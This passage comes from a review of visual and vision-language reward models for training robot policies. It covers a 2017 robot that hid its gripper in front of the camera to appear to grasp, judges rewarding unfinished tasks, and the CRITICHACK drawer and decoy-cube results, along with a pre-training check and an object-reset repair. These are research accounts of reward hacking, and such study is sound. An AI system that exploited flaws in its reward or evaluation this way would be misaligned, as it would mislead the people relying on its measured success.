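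Length is only a rough measure of how easy code is to edit. A longer program that gives the leaf and the apple separate, clearly named shapes may be easier to edit than a short one that merges them into one outline. Similarity to the reference code is a poor substitute. On TikZ diagrams, Kaduri and colleagues' programs produced more accurate pictures than the fine-tuned model's, but their score for resembling the reference code fell from 7.0 to 3.1. The lower score could mean that the code was worse or that it drew the same diagram in a different way.

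A screenshot of a web page leaves out even more, such as whether an online shop's "Buy" button works or whether the page fits on a phone. A designer could add goal images that show the page after a click or at another screen size. But no screenshot shows whether the next programmer can understand the code. To reward that, someone has to write rules about the code or use a judge that reads it.

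## What policies learn when trained against a visual score

Researchers usually test a visual score on recorded attempts, by checking that successes score higher than failures. During training, however, the policy changes to raise its score, and some of its new attempts may look unlike any in the recordings. Anyone who relies on the test therefore assumes that the score will rank these new attempts well too.

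Lee and colleagues have some evidence for this assumption. They saved versions of a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's average error on recordings left out of its training data, and used the versions to train policies on three simulated tasks. The more accurate versions produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But Mattson and colleagues found a much weaker connection on their sweeping task, and some of the encoders that Ma and colleagues tested did worse when a planner searched more thoroughly for high scores. Even a perfect correlation with success rates would only show which of two reward models to choose, not what the policies do when they fail.

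### A misleading view or a wrong judgement

A failed attempt can get a high score because the camera doesn't show what went wrong, or because the judge scores a visible failure wrongly. Showing the same frames to a careful person can distinguish these errors. If the person also sees a success, the problem is the camera view.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. During training, a person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot trained on that reward.

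The judges here were people, not a network, and their mistake was understandable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they saw the robot from a single perspective. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

A comparator would have had the same trouble, because a gripper in front of an object can look nearly the same as a goal image of a gripper around it. A second camera at a different angle could supply the missing depth information, but a better encoder couldn't recover it from the same picture.

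### Rising rewards without a single success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. They gave a video of each attempt and a description of the task to Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model behind both Robometer and RoboReward, which was supposed to output a reward of 1 if the robot had finished and 0 if not. It often output 1 when the arm had only picked up the nut. As training went on, the agent collected more and more of these rewards but never completed the task.

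Their remedy rewrites the instruction and leaves the model unchanged. It starts from a few successful demonstrations, three for each simulated task, in which somebody has marked the frames that show success. A program cuts each demonstration off at every frame, so a demonstration of 100 frames gives 100 clips, most of them unfinished. A second vision-language model looks at examples that the judge got wrong and suggests a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

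(share of unfinished clips scored 0) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips scored 1),

and makes 100 such attempts. The weight of 0.01 means that avoiding false rewards matters far more than recognising every success.

On a can-moving task, with the original wording, the model rewarded all the finished clips but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a total of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new wording, it rewarded 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a total of 1.007. A wording that made the model always answer 0 would score almost as much, 1.000, but the robot would learn nothing from it. The search rarely recovers from such a wording, so the researchers ran it ten times and kept the best result.

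The new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut. On a physical robot learning to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate with a hand-written success test.

Some of the new instructions are strange. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model scores that description as a better match for the images. The search therefore adapts the wording to one model's errors, so the wording may not suit another model. The 0% rate of false rewards was measured on the same clips that the program used to choose the wording, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. Those clips all show successful demonstrations, so they don't include the failures that a policy might discover in training. The higher success rates are better evidence, though they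 don't show how the remaining attempts failed.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined those failures directly in *CRITICHACK*. In their main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. They count it as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. They determined the outcomes from the drawers' positions in the simulator, which the reward models didn't receive.

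The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded in 17.2% and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each training run then added 5,040 attempts, with a reward at the end of each. In the main experiment, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of video and the instruction to open the middle drawer. As a control, the researchers trained the same policy on the true result, measured by how far the middle drawer had come out. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

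| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five runs with Robometer's success estimate and in three repeat runs. The small increase in wrong-object failures with the true reward is within the margin of error. The policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy as those trained on the true reward, so a larger overall change in behaviour doesn't explain the difference.

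Robometer appeared to be working if you looked only at the success rate. The success rate also hides part of the problem, because an attempt still counts as a success when the robot opens both drawers. Over all eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from attempts in which the robot also pulled out the upper drawer, compared with only about a quarter with the true reward.

Liang and colleagues' published recipe penalizes the robot at each step by 1 minus the estimated progress, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also passed it about 60 steps earlier on average, out of 300. Pulling the upper drawer therefore let the robot avoid many steps of penalties.

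Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row of the next table covers 120 attempts, made in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies' wrong-object failures differ by 14.2 points. The size of this gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

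### How a good average hid the error

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

The higher figure comes from the other failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress. Successes were easy to tell apart from these, with an AUROC of 0.914. There were 352 of them and only 72 wrong-object failures, so the overall figure is

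(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914)/424 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

The drawers were visible, so this is an error of judgement. To find its source, the researchers kept the video frames and changed the instruction. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward made the same mistake.

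Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on videos with mismatched instructions, but an instruction taken at random from another task probably rarely refers to a different drawer in the same cabinet. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes become more common

A wrong-object failure doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common. To explain why, Luo and colleagues use a standard simplified model of training. The policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The size of the penalty is a number called the temperature, multiplied by a measure of the difference between the two policies' behaviour (the KL divergence). In the best policy under this model, how often an attempt occurs follows the rule

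new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / temperature).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results need to be divided by their sum to add up to 100%. Suppose every attempt with the same outcome gets the same reward, and the temperature is 0.5.

| Outcome | Old share | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Share × exponential | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 33% |
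| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.78 | 4.76 | 0.67 | 26% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both nearly double, while low-scoring failures become less common. At a high temperature, the policy changes only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts, here 0.38. In the actual drawer experiment, Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

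Lower temperatures let training change the policy more, which makes the highest score matter more. Suppose opening the wrong drawer scored 0.82, slightly more than a success. At a temperature of 0.5, the success rate would still rise from 17% to 32%. At 0.01, it would fall to 14%, and 86% of attempts would open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only change how often the policy used each of 24 fixed random inputs. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

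In five runs with another starting policy, the researchers also compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training, to see where the extra successes and wrong-object failures came from. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. This fits the rule that both outcomes grow mainly by replacing low-scoring attempts.

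To test the rule numerically, they applied it to the original policy's 512 attempts, choosing the temperature that produced the same rise in reward as training had. The rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. One reason it underestimated the failures may be that it only changes how often a policy does things it already does, whereas training can also produce new behaviour. If a starting policy never puts its gripper in front of the camera, the rule can't predict that it might learn to.

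### Swapping two cubes

In the second task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position. If it takes the cube from one position more often, it takes the cube from the other position less often, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the right cube. The score for stacking the decoy should therefore be compared with the score for stacking the right cube, not with the average over all attempts.

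Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would make decoy stacks more common when a similar-looking red decoy was in that position. They expected no increase when the cubes swapped places. They also expected none when the decoy in the second position was sometimes blue, because Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the red one much better and the policy's choice of position did not depend on the decoy's color.

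| Position of the right cube | Decoy | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

Training on the true result removed the decoy stacks in the first placement too, so Robometer caused the increase there. In the other two placements, training on Robometer raised the success rate to 88% and 84%. With the same reward model and starting policy, swapping two cubes turned a harmful reward into a useful one. No one could have predicted this difference from a general accuracy figure for Robometer.

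### A check before training

The rule leads to a check that anyone can make before training:

1. Run the starting policy, which took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

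A simulator can supply the labels. For a physical robot, a person can watch the videos, which is much less work than labelling all 5,040 attempts of a training run. On videos of the real arm before training, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, against 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have revealed the problem there too.

Luo and colleagues tried the check in nine studies, and its prediction was correct in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. That is a good record, but the studies covered only two tasks. The person making the check must also know which failure to look for and which attempts that failure could replace. In the cube task, comparing with the average of all attempts would have been misleading, because the robot stacked nothing in many of them.

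### Putting the other objects back

If the check flags a reward, gentler training doesn't help much, since it only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. A success classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts worked as a replacement for Robometer. Luo and colleagues also developed a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, a program returns the simulator to each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the scene again. Robometer then scores the altered frames. A robot that opened the upper drawer gets no credit, because the drawer is back where it started.

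On the starting policy's drawer attempts, the repair lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, nearly the same as with the true reward. In the cube placement where Robometer had done harm, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the policies trained with the repair succeeded in 18.3% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%.

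Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, also failed. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than that, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit the positions of objects, and someone has to decide which objects the instruction names. The access claim therefore no longer holds during training, although the finished policy can run on a physical robot. The repair may also be unsuitable when the robot has to move an unnamed object to reach the named one, because putting the obstacle back could place it inside the robot's arm.

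### What applies to goal images

Robometer and RoboReward both take an instruction as input, and some of their errors come from language. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns reward models that give conflicting scores to the same attempt when the instruction is paraphrased. A goal image has no wording to paraphrase, and it can also show which drawer to open. If the photograph shows the middle drawer open and the upper one in its starting position, pulling out the upper drawer makes the view less like the photograph, and even pixel distance should reflect the difference.

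The rule about frequencies still applies, because it involves only frequencies and rewards. With a goal image, different failures may score well, such as copying the arm's pose without moving the object, and training would then make those failures more common. A comparator that is insensitive to position, like the DINO reward for charts, might also give a high score to an open drawer in the wrong place. In the 2017 maze, the agent that stayed in the hallway had found another outcome with a fairly high score.

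The check should work for these rewards too, since it only requires scoring the starting policy's attempts against the goal image. It is less useful for an agent that learns from scratch, because random movements may not include the failures that later become common. The repair is harder to transfer because a goal image shows every object in the scene, and someone would still have to list the ones that matter.

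The closest evidence from Luo and colleagues comes from LIV, which they used to measure the cosine similarity between the final frame and the instruction. They trained four policies on this score in the restricted version of the cube task, using both the blue and the near-red decoy. In 256 test attempts with the blue decoy, successes fell from 81 to 16 and decoy stacks rose from 72 to 177. Policies trained on the true result succeeded 226 times, but their LIV scores fell. Training on LIV caused no clear increase in decoy stacks with the near-red decoy, or in wrong-object failures on the drawer task. Training on an embedding similarity can therefore steer a policy towards the wrong object, though it doesn't always.

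Gumbsch and colleagues tested a reward closer to a goal image, taken from an earlier method called RoboCLIP, which compares the embedding of an attempt's video with that of a demonstration. Agents trained on it solved none of the four Meta-World tasks, but this doesn't show whether they exploited the score or learned nothing from it. Neither team trained a policy on its distance to a goal image and checked which failures became more common.
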